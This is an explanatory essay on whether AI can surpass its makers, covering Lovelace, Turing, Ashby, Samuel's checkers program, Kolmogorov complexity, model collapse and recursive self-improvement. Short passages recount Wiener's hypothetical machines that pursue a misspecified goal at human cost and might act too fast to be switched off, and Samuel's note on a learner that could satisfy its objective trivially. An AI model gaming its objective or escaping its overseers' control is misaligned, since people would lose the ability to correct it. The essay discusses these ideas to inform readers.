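# Whether AI Can Exceed the People Who Build It, and Whether the Limits of Neuroscience Matter

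## What it would mean for a machine to exceed its makers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Since the mid-twentieth century, computer scientists and philosophers have argued over whether such a machine could become more intelligent than the people who build it. Many people think it could not, usually because they believe that people who do not understand their own brains cannot build a machine smarter than themselves.

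In a post from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, the writer asks how AI could emulate the human mind when nobody understands everything the brain does, and adds that the humans who create AI have misconceptions, biases and limitations. Jerry Hildenbrand says more bluntly in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* that AI is all code and that the programmers do all of the thinking and learning. He was commenting on an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 64% thought it likely that AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can. At least a quarter of the sample must have said both. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could match people at everything without surpassing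 them at anything, but the overlap suggests that "surpass human intelligence" is a loose phrase.

### Three separate claims

The everyday argument combines several claims that can be true or false independently. One is that a machine can do only what its makers could already do. Another is that nobody can build intelligence without first understanding the brain. A third, which people tend to raise once somebody mentions chess programs or translation software, is that automating tasks, however many, never amounts to replacing a general mind. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform new tasks across many domains, rather than skill at a fixed list of tasks.

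Some people hold one of these claims without the others. The statistician I. J. Good did the most to launch the argument that machines can exceed their makers, and he expected them to outdo people at every kind of intellectual work. Yet he also accepted a mild version of the claim about neuroscience. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he held that designing such a machine would require people to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

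The computer scientist Peter Denning comes close to the claim about tasks. According to InternetUA's *ШІ ніколи не стане людиною* ("AI will never become human", 2026), Denning's book *Turing's Mistake* rests on tacit knowledge, the large part of human competence that nobody can put into words or symbols. Denning places common sense, practical skill, everyday dealings with other people, feeling and culture beyond the reach of machine learning. One example is Cyc, a project from the 1980s whose staff spent forty years writing down common-sense facts and reached 25 million entries, but never produced an intelligent system. Cyc's failure is good evidence against writing knowledge in by hand, but much weaker evidence against systems that learn. Denning also expects networks of machines to form a tacit knowledge of their own that people cannot read, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that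 makers limit what they make.

Because the claims are separate, evidence against one may not count against the others. A chess program that beats its programmers is evidence against the idea that a machine's makers limit what it can do, but not evidence that a list of automated tasks will ever add up to a general mind.

### At what, and than whom

Saying that a machine exceeds people means little without specifying the task and the people it is compared with. The neuroscientist Dean Burnett (2025) made this complaint in *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, about a news item on a planned Meta laboratory that was to pursue AI exceeding the powers of the human brain. Burnett pointed out that engineers measure power in watts, and that the brain runs on about 20 of them while a large language model needs vastly more. Any working AI system is therefore already "more powerful" than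 a brain, in a sense nobody should care about. "Smarter" also means little without a specified task. In November 2026, *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human* (Landymore, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive was calling AI models smarter than top scientists, while the company's results in mathematics were openly disputed. A model could find a proof that no mathematician had found and still be worse than a graduate student at deciding which experiment to run next.

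Whether people say AI is smarter than humans depends on which humans and which tasks they are asked about. In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American adult citizens whether AI thinks better or worse than various people. Against the average person, 33% said better and 29% said worse. Against a college professor the result was nearly tied, at 30% to 29%, while against a toddler AI led by 45 points. AI led people by 44% to 18% on questions of fact and by 33% to 28% on complex reasoning, but trailed by 25% to 37% on creativity. These figures measure what people believe about AI, not how well it performs, but they show that "is AI smarter than us?" combines several different questions, which the following grid lays out.

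| | Than one person | Than a team | Than all of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At one task** | A calculator multiplies faster than the engineer who designed it | A chess program beats everyone who built it, even when they confer | A chess program beats all the world's players pooling their skill |
| **At most intellectual tasks** | A system does most mental work better than a given adult | A system does the work of a laboratory better than its staff do | A system does better than all human experts together |
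| **At designing AI** | A system designs better AI than one skilled researcher | A system designs better AI than the company that made it | A system designs better AI than the entire field |

A machine can easily exceed its makers at a single task. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI which cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company's defence is that most people cannot do these things either. Pocket calculators have been able to do the multiplication for decades, but hardly anyone would call them intelligent. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table from "Levels of AGI", a scheme that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The table lists calculator software as "Narrow Non-AI" and AlphaZero, a program that taught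 itself chess and Go, as "Superhuman Narrow AI".

Machines already exceed their makers at single tasks, so the claim that they never can must be about something broader. The DeepMind scheme grades breadth and skill separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes its grades for general systems: a "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th, a "virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "superhuman" one above every human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a single threshold, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Both measure machines against a list of things that people do, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) explicitly uses human abilities as the reference point. This choice favours people, because machines lose marks for each human skill they lack, while people lose none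 for lacking the skills of machines.

Designing AI is one intellectual task among many, but it has its own row in the grid because a machine that did it well could improve itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and judges that no system has done so yet. Performance also varies within this row. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out an experiment specified by someone else, but remains well behind them at choosing what to aim for.

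Good's definition is at the opposite extreme from the calculator. It describes an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because those activities include designing machines, Good inferred that such a machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". The technology of the time was far from this. Good wrote that machines were better at routine calculation, in both speed and accuracy, and that people had more imagination, in a line reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

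Taken literally, "any man however clever" and the DeepMind scheme's "outperforms 100% of humans" both compare a machine with one person at a time. A machine slightly better than the cleverest individual in every subject might still do worse than an institute of a thousand specialists, at least until its owner ran a thousand copies of it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) addresses this by defining superintelligence as AI that outperforms collective human expertise.

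The makers usually belong in the middle column. They are the people who design and train a system, typically a team at one company, not the millions whose writing or games it learned from. They are rarely champions at what they automate. A team of decent amateur players can build a chess program that beats every one of them and still loses to a grandmaster. It can therefore be far easier for a machine to exceed its makers than to exceed humanity, and an argument that rules out only the latter does not show that makers limit what they make.

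### Performance and experience

Many objections to AI concern something other than performance. According to the ISACA post, AI systems lack empathy, suffering, fear and a sense of humour, and may appear to have emotions without feeling any. Most Americans seem to agree. In an Economist poll published by YouGov (2026), 83% endorsed a line, adapted from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, saying that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. All of this could be true of a machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician. Exceeding people, in the sense that matters here, means only outperforming them, which is a separate question from whether the machine has experiences.

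The DeepMind scheme keeps the separation. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes it, the scheme counts only what a system can do, whatever the process behind it. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes a rival tradition, with followers in neuroscience and cognitive science, that rejects the separation. In this tradition, real intelligence requires inner states such as consciousness, and everything else may be mimicry. The same paper acknowledges that nobody can measure those states directly, so they are a poor test of whether one system exceeds another.

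A more interesting challenge comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in the 1980s. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* explains the theory by comparing consciousness to a staff meeting at which the brain's specialised parts share information and ask for help. Routine tasks can be done without consciousness, but new or complicated ones require it. If the same is true of machines, high performance and consciousness might go together. Baars doubts it, and says that there is not "a shred of evidence" for conscious computing. Even if the theory is right, researchers would still find out whether a machine outperforms people by giving both the same task.

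### Brains, programs and trained models

The brain is relevant to the argument because people do not understand it and because it loosely inspired most current AI. Its signalling cells, called neurons, collect signals from other neurons. When those signals add up to enough, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse. The pulse travels to junctions called synapses, where it usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Some synapses have a stronger effect than others, and their strength changes with experience. Most neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of how animals learn. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them.

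Good guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a great deal of artificial neural circuitry. Today's leading systems are artificial neural networks, though they resemble a brain only loosely. An artificial neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the output to the next layer. The weights correspond roughly to the strengths of synapses in a brain. Together with a few other adjustable numbers, they make up the model's parameters, and a large model has billions or trillions of them.

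Training differs from programming mainly in where a model's numbers, called parameters, come from. A programmer who wants to block junk mail might write a rule by hand that moves a message to the junk folder if it mentions a lottery and the sender is unknown. Somebody can trace anything such a program does to a line of code. In training, an automatic process adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs score better, instead of a programmer writing its behaviour by hand.

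A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, starts with more or less random parameters and a huge store of text in which it has to predict each next word. (Strictly these are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris". Early on, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.10. The usual score, known as the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, about 2.30 in this case, and lower is better. A procedure called backpropagation then works back from the output through the computations that produced it, and finds how much the loss *L* would change if each parameter *w* were slightly larger. Every parameter takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

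*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The number *η* sets the size of the step. If "Paris" now gets a probability of 0.12, the loss has fallen to about 2.12. The computer repeats this over trillions of words, and nobody writes a rule about capitals or France.

Unlike training a model to predict text, reinforcement learning doesn't require a right answer to copy. The system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its parameters to make whatever led to high rewards more likely. Its developers have to define success, but they don't have to know how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, can play many games with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the moves that tended to come before wins become more likely. Developers also train language models this way, for instance by having a model attempt a programming problem many times and rewarding the attempts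 that pass an automatic test.

Hildenbrand's picture, in which the programmers do all of the learning, fits the junk-mail rule well but a trained model badly. The makers of a trained model choose the data, the design of the network and the reward, and they write the code for a procedure that changes the parameters. Running that procedure on the data sets the parameters' values.

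## The claim that a machine contains only what its makers put in

The idea that a thing cannot surpass its source is much older than computers. René Descartes famously argued in the *Meditations* (1641) that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. He held that a stone, for example, can come only from something that already contains whatever is in the stone, either in the same form or in a higher one. He used this principle in a proof of God's existence. Since he was imperfect but had an idea of a perfect being, he concluded that the idea must have come from such a being. If the same principle applies to intelligence, an engineer cannot build a machine more intelligent than the engineer.

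Descartes's principle probably does not apply here. He used "reality" to mean something like a degree of independent existence, so that a substance has more of it than its properties do, and God has more than any finite thing. Nobody has shown that intelligence works this way. The principle also concerns the total cause of a thing, which for a machine that learns includes everything it learns from as well as its engineers. Somebody could therefore accept the principle and still expect machines to exceed their makers.

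Some of Descartes's first readers doubted the principle. In objections he printed with the *Meditations*, they pointed out that sun, rain and earth seem to produce flies and plants, though they are lifeless themselves. Descartes replied that either flies and plants have no perfection that lifeless matter lacks, or the sun, rain and earth are not their whole cause.

The version people quote about computers comes from Ada Lovelace. Charles Babbage had designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer, but never built it. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), her commentary on an article about the engine, Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, as the text of the note in *Ada Lovelace* (2012) shows. But she also expected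 that rearranging mathematical formulas to suit the engine would shed new light on many subjects, according to the longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*.

Later writers turned this remark about one design into a rule about all computers. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) wrote in *Fortune* that a researcher could get nothing original out of a machine without first painstakingly teaching it how to be original, and that its performance therefore depended on its instructor's intelligence.

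### Turing's replies

The mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in a 1950 paper on whether machines can think. On one reading, her remark means that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing said that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had done his own calculations in a hurry. He thought the opposite view wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. For example, a person can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

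A machine's ability to surprise its maker is weak evidence against the claim, since faulty machines do that too. Turing's proposal for learning machines is a better answer. He suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by reward and punishment, instead of programming an adult mind. He expected that its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. This changes what "know how to order it" means. The teacher, like a developer using reinforcement learning today, needs only to recognise a right answer, rather than order every step as Babbage's engine required. In 1950 this was still mostly an idea. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

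### A machine that builds something more complicated than itself

Factories make the claim look like common sense. A machine tool is more complicated than the screws it turns out, and it is natural to suppose that a builder is always more complicated than what it builds. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this problem in lectures in 1948 and 1949, and designed a machine on paper for which it isn't true. His machine, which he called an automaton, sits among a supply of loose parts and has four components:

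- The constructor reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
- The copier duplicates a description without building anything from it.
- The controller switches the constructor and the copier on in the right order, puts the new copy of the description into the new machine, and releases it.
- The description is a long coded chain that specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller.

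When the controller starts the process, the constructor follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller inserts the duplicate. This produces a second automaton identical to the first, which can do the same again. The design works because the automaton uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. Otherwise the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Biologists later found that living cells use DNA in both ways.

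Getting a more complicated machine takes one more step. Write *D* for the constructor, copier and controller together, *F* for some extra device, and φ(*X*) for the description of *X*. With an arrow for "builds", the two cases are:

*D* + φ(*D*) → *D* + φ(*D*)

*D* + φ(*D* + *F*) → *D* + *F* + φ(*D* + *F*)

In the second line, the parent lacks device *F*, but its constructor can build anything that has a description, so the offspring has all the parent's working parts plus *F*.

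In the second line, the description already contained the design of *F* and somebody had to write it, so a follower of Descartes could fairly object that nothing new has appeared. Von Neumann answered that descriptions can also change by accident. A random change in the part that describes *D* will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but a random change in the part that describes *F* produces a different device, and the offspring passes the change on to its descendants. Over many generations, descriptions can become longer and more elaborate without anybody writing them.

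Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build things as complex as themselves or more so. He never gave an exact measure of complexity, and a machine with more parts isn't necessarily more intelligent. Random changes are far more likely to spoil a machine than to improve it. So the automaton shows that a machine can build something at least as complex as itself, but improvement requires some way to sort good changes from bad ones.

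### How selection gets past the designer

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1952 he published the article "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" He set aside machines that win by brute calculation, since they only run their designer's own method faster. He wanted to know whether a machine could arrive at a better strategy than its designer could give it.

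Ashby argued that a machine could play a game better than its designer. A source of random variation, such as electrical noise, changes the way the machine plays. Most of the changes are useless, but among enough of them a few will be better than anything the designer would have thought of. The machine tries the changes out in games, keeps those that win, and repeats the process from the improved player. The designer needs to supply only the test for winning, and anyone who knows the rules can tell a win from a loss.

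The machine learns from the games which strategies win, and its designer never had that knowledge. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, therefore describes the true designer as both the person who built the machine and the environment that sends it information. This combination is close to what Descartes would have called the total cause.

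Four years later, Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) extended the idea to intelligence in general. Ashby argued that producing ideas is easy, and that intelligence is the ability to select the right answer from the possible ones. A child doodling symbols might happen to write cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1. If each of the thirteen symbols could have been any of fifty, specifying the equation takes about 73 binary digits. Ashby calculated that if each left or right turn of the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air is read as a digit, the equation appears more than a hundred thousand times a second. The child isn't a mathematician, because they would just as readily write that the sum is 2, whereas someone who learns mathematics stops writing the wrong versions.

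He then answered the critic who says that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, "so it can do no more than he can". He suggested that medieval engineers must often have argued in a similar way that no machine worked by a man gives out more work than he puts in, so no machine can amplify his power. Yet one stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running without breaking any law of physics, because most of the energy comes from the coal.

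Ashby thought selection could be amplified in the same way. A gardener selects a sieve, and the sieve selects the stones from the soil. Somebody who needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit choice by deciding on Green. The secretary who then finds Green's number picks it out from 50,000 others, a choice of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. The extra selection comes from the telephone directory, much as the stoker's extra energy comes from the coal. (The information-theoretic version of the claim, that processing cannot add information, depends on whether a machine has an outside supply of this kind.)

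Ashby had already built a small working example, the homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle that was supposed to settle at the centre. Whenever the needles drifted off, the machine changed its own settings until they stayed at the centre. It drew on about 300,000 combinations of settings that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, and he hadn't foreseen which ones would work.

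This method could take far too long. Suppose an answer has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. A machine that can test only complete answers faces 100¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, more than any conceivable computer could get through. If the machine can test each component separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, and at one per second it finishes in a little over a day. A useful test therefore has to show whether an imperfect answer is getting better, as well as recognise a perfect one. Ashby gave reasons for thinking that many real problems break into parts that can be tested separately, but didn't prove it.

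### The checkers program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had spent years of his spare time on programs that play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

Trying every line of play was out of the question, since Samuel put the number of possible move choices at about 10⁴⁰. His program looked some moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score:

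score = *w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + *w*₃*t*₃ + …

Each term *t* measured some feature of the board, and each weight *w* set how much that feature counted for or against a position. The program then worked backwards to the best move, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. Samuel wrote a list of 38 terms, and the program used 16 of them at a time. Some had little to do with what checkers players talk about. One, which Samuel had found more or less by accident, measured how the pieces were spread around a diagonal of the board. He didn't know the right weights, or even which ones should be negative.

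The program found weights by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with a score based on looking ahead from the current one. If the scores differed, it adjusted the weights to bring them closer. It also swapped terms that contributed little for others from the list. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, and copied Alpha's when Alpha won. When Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck with a scoring system that small changes couldn't improve. Most of these adjustments were educated guesses, so the program searched far more efficiently than it would have with Ashby's random variation. Modern self-play programs use the same basic arrangement on a much larger scale.

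In a first series of 28 games, play improved from extremely poor to what Samuel reported as "better-than-average". Progress was erratic. Alpha won 16 games and lost 12, with five of the losses in the last seven games. Samuel then made the learning procedure more stable and ran a second series, in which Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost four and drew six. After 13 or 14 games, the program had identified many terms that had started with the wrong sign.

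This achievement was modest in that the program exceeded one person at one task, and after 28 games it still couldn't win a standard ending with two kings against one. It also isn't a pure case of Ashby's chess player, because it could look up to 20 moves ahead, counting both sides, so it could calculate further than any human opponent. But calculation can't explain the improvement, since the computer was no faster at the end of a series of games than at the beginning. The weights had changed, and Samuel hadn't supplied the new ones. He had also chosen not to give the program standard openings or other human playing techniques.

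Burck could correctly reply that Samuel had instructed the machine in how to learn, but a method for learning checkers is different from skill at checkers. The claim does hold for the features the program weighed. Samuel had listed them all, and he had found no satisfactory way to make the program invent its own.

### Why Wiener and Samuel disagreed

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, thought the checkers program refuted the claim. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attributed to "the man in the street" the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. He rejected this completely, writing that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence was that the program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours, and that people who had played it found originality in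 its tactics and even in how it weighted its strategy.

Samuel disagreed in a reply in Science that September. In extracts from Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing that has not been put in, except for the occasional malfunction. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the same line with the words "Wiener, to the contrary" in the middle. Samuel added that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

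Samuel wrote this even though his own checkers program had outplayed him. He and Wiener didn't dispute the facts, and they were mostly talking about different things. Wiener meant that a machine can outperform its designer in ways the designer doesn't foresee, while Samuel meant that the machine's purposes come from people. In Samuel's 1959 paper, for example, the learning procedure couldn't change one term in the score, the difference in the number of pieces, because that term defined the task. If a programmer reversed its sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and its learning would make it better at giving pieces away.

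The claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is literally false of Samuel's own program, which produced weights that nobody had put in. Read as a claim about purposes, it is consistent with everything Wiener reported. Wiener's fears even depend on it, because in his examples the machine carries out exactly the purpose that people gave it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose unsold bottles bankrupt the owner, and a machine that learns from war games and wins on points but sacrifices the nation's survival, because the rules for victory don't match what the country wants.

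Wiener and Samuel did disagree about control. Wiener thought that people who choose a machine's purpose may still be unable to control what it does, because it can act faster than they can understand it, and they may realise too late that they should have switched it off. Samuel saw little to fear, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the technology neither a myth nor a threat to man. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he described Wiener's later worries as almost paranoid and largely unjustified, and noted that in 1952 Wiener had expected computers to remain severely limited. Samuel's 1981 judgement was about how much harm computers had done by then, and has no bearing on whether they can exceed the people who program them.

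### What the makers still choose

Most versions of the claim fail. A machine can play a game better than its programmer, using knowledge the programmer never had, and a builder can be simpler than what it builds. Samuel's point about purposes, that the makers choose the test, still holds. A learning program can set itself intermediate goals, as Samuel's did whenever it gave a feature more weight, but the test determines which of those goals count as progress.

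A footnote in Samuel's 1959 paper explains why a learning program needs a standard set by its maker. Alpha, the learning player in his checkers program, adjusted its weights to make its earlier scores agree with its later ones. It could have made them agree perfectly by scoring every position on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, but it would have learned nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to count pieces.

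The makers' choice of test limits a machine much less than the original claim suggests, at least where the test doesn't depend on the makers' skill. A weak checkers player can tell who won a game, and so can set up a program that becomes a strong player. If Samuel had instead rewarded the moves he thought were good, the program would have been much more limited, because it would have had no way to correct his mistakes.

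## What information theory forbids and what it allows

Ashby's way of amplifying selection needs an outside supply, such as the telephone directory. A theorem limits how much information a program can produce without such a supply. Information in this sense is different from intelligence, so the theorem does not support some people's conclusion that AI cannot improve itself.

### Kolmogorov complexity and its bound

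The theorem concerns Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are too few short programs to print most strings of that length. Fewer than one in a million strings of a given length have a program at least 20 bits shorter than themselves.

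The choice of programming language changes K(*x*) by no more than a fixed amount, whatever *x* is. Running time doesn't count at all, so a program that needs longer than the age of the universe is as good a description as one of the same length that finishes in a second. (Computer scientists also use "complexity" for how fast a problem's running time grows with its size. *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a separate argument, that this growth will keep AI from doing much better than people.)

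Suppose a program *p* runs without any input and prints another program *q*. Then "run *p*" is itself a description of *q*, so *q* cannot be much more complex than *p*:

K(*q*) ≤ K(*p*) + *c*

The constant *c* is the length of a short, fixed piece of code that rebuilds *p* from its shortest description and runs it. If *p* also reads an input *x*, anyone who wants to reproduce *q* needs *x* as well, and the bound becomes

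K(*q*) ≤ K(*p*) + |*x*| + *c*

where |*x*| is the length of the input in bits (plus a small term to mark where it ends). A small program that reads a terabyte of data can therefore print something about a terabyte more complex than itself. Von Neumann's automaton obeys the same bound, because the accidental changes to its description count as input.

### Does more intelligence need more complexity?

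*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) reports the argument against self-improvement that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity than its own. A Twitter user, Anton, gives a fuller version, which the blog post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and answers. Anton defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. On this view, a more intelligent program expresses more of the world's complexity, so its Kolmogorov complexity must be higher. To improve itself, a program would have to output a more complex successor, which the limit on Turing machines rules out.

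This argument falls short of a proof because more intelligence does not always need more complexity. For example, a program that plays checkers by exhaustive search can be short, because it contains only the rules and the instruction to search. It tries every legal move, then every reply, and so on until each game ends. It then works backwards from the results to the best move, as Samuel's program did from its scores. Given enough time it plays perfectly, so no program, however complex, can play better. But with Samuel's figure of about 10⁴⁰ move choices, a computer that examined a billion of them a second would need roughly 3 × 10²³ years.

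Now suppose the search program prints a table of the best move in every position instead of playing. The table is astronomically long, but its Kolmogorov complexity is barely higher than that of the program that prints it. A player with the table can move at once. The search program has therefore produced a player that is far better in practice, without violating the bound.

High complexity alone doesn't help, either. A file of a million coin tosses is far more complex than the search program, but it can't play checkers.

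In theory, the same trade of length for time works for intelligence in general. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) describes a computable system that searches through all programs up to a chosen length and running time. If any program within those limits outperforms human intelligence, Hutter's system does too, but it takes longer by a constant factor that Hutter says is very large.

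*Contra Anton* makes a similar objection about prediction. An ideal reasoner can be a short program, because it needs little more than a rule for how likely each hypothesis is before any evidence arrives and a rule for updating. A bad reasoner can be extremely complex, because a full description of it has to include every mistake it makes in particular situations. One commenter on the post compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them. The other predicts the path better using only the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity.

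Other commenters looked for a version of Anton's argument that works. If the first program is the shortest possible at its level of accuracy, any more accurate program must be at least as long, which leaves very little room for improvement. But a program written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest at its level. Anton's premise also holds for a program that must eventually learn to predict every sequence up to some high level of complexity, because that program must itself be highly complex. However, people only need an AI that can cope with this world, not every possible one.

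The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already answered much the same argument in 2008, in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He accepted that a sealed system without a source of true randomness cannot raise its Kolmogorov complexity. If a program simulates an evolutionary contest among 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner, the winner is no more complex than the rules of the contest. But he called it a non sequitur to conclude that such a system cannot improve itself, because taking in random bits would raise its complexity without making it more intelligent.

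Yudkowsky's main example is a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which life evolves, develops science and spreads between galaxies. By this measure, the civilization and everything it has learned amount to 400 bits. The person who spent a couple of months writing the program is far more complex, but no more capable than the civilization. Nobody has such a program or the computing power to run it, so the example shows only that low complexity and great ability are compatible.

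Yudkowsky accepted one real limit. No program can always tell whether any program it is given will eventually stop, and a particular program can do this for all programs only up to roughly its own size. A self-improving mind with no senses could not get past this limit, but the limit is very distant, and Yudkowsky saw no way for people to get past it either.

### Facts that a sealed program cannot deduce

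Part of Anton's argument is correct. A program cannot work out a fact that it has never observed and that nothing it knows implies. Suppose somebody shuffles a deck of cards in another room. The deck has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so it takes 226 bits to specify one. A program that hasn't seen the cards can list every order, including the right one, but neither it nor any smarter program it writes can tell which one is right.

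Much of what people want from AI depends partly on facts that reasoning alone cannot settle, such as how patients will respond to a new drug. Reasoning can narrow the possibilities, but observation is needed to decide among those that remain.

Claude Shannon's information theory expresses the same limit with probabilities. The mutual information between two quantities, I(*X*; *Y*), is the number of bits by which learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*, on average. If *X* is the order of the deck and *Y* is its top card, the mutual information is log₂ 52, or 5.7 bits. Now let *X* be something a model is supposed to learn, *P*(now) its current parameters, and *P*(next) its parameters after a round of training on its own outputs. The data-processing inequality gives

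I(*X*; *P*(next)) ≤ I(*X*; *P*(now))

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. The model generates training data from its current parameters and random sampling, and a training procedure then computes new parameters from the current ones and that data. They assume that neither step uses information about *X* beyond what the current parameters contain. Under that assumption, the new parameters are a processed version of the old ones, and processing can lose information about *X* but cannot add any, whatever the training method.

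An outside signal breaks that assumption. If training also uses a signal *S*, such as a measurement or a proof checker's verdict, the limit rises:

I(*X*; *P*(next)) ≤ I(*X*; *P*(now)) + I(*X*; *S* | *P*(now), data)

The last term is the information about *X* that *S* adds to what the model and its own data already contained. A yes-or-no verdict can add at most one bit, so ten thousand verdicts can add at most ten thousand bits.

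Like the bound on Kolmogorov complexity, the inequality limits information, not skill. Turing's point about consequences applies here too. The rules of checkers determine the result of perfect play, so a model that has the rules can work out the result by calculation, without more information.

### Models that learn from their own output

The best-known early evidence about such loops was discouraging. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that generative models degrade when each generation trains on the output of the one before, an effect called model collapse. Rare kinds of data disappear first. If a model uses some word once in a million words, a sample of a million words has a 37% chance of not containing it. If the word is missing, a model that copies the sample exactly will never use it, and neither will its successors.

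Later work found that the outcome depends heavily on what happens to the real data. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, mixing real data into each round, or letting it accumulate, can stabilize the process. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that collapse persists in larger models and that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. These findings may be compatible, since synthetic data can do harm that doesn't grow from round to round.

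Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, uses model collapse to argue against self-improvement in general. In Zenil's mathematical model, a share α of each round's training data is real and the rest comes from the current AI model. If α shrinks towards zero, finite samples keep losing rare cases, as with the missing word. Small errors also build up because too little real data remains to correct them, and the AI model's picture of the world drifts at random. Zenil concludes that this degeneration is inevitable whatever the AI model's design, citing the data-processing inequality.

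Most of the argument rests on the condition that α shrinks towards zero. Zenil also proves that if α stays constant, and the AI model can represent any distribution of data, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − α each round. With α at 0.1, less than a tenth of the original error remains after 22 rounds. (Real models can't represent everything, so some error would persist.)

Zenil justifies the condition by arguing that a truly self-improving AI must eventually rely mostly on its own output. This seems to confuse independence from people with independence from the world. An AI could do without human-written data by running its own experiments, and the results would still count as real data in Zenil's model. Such an AI could also meet the standard Zenil proposes, which is that a proposed law or design should survive a test whose outcome the AI's beliefs do not determine.

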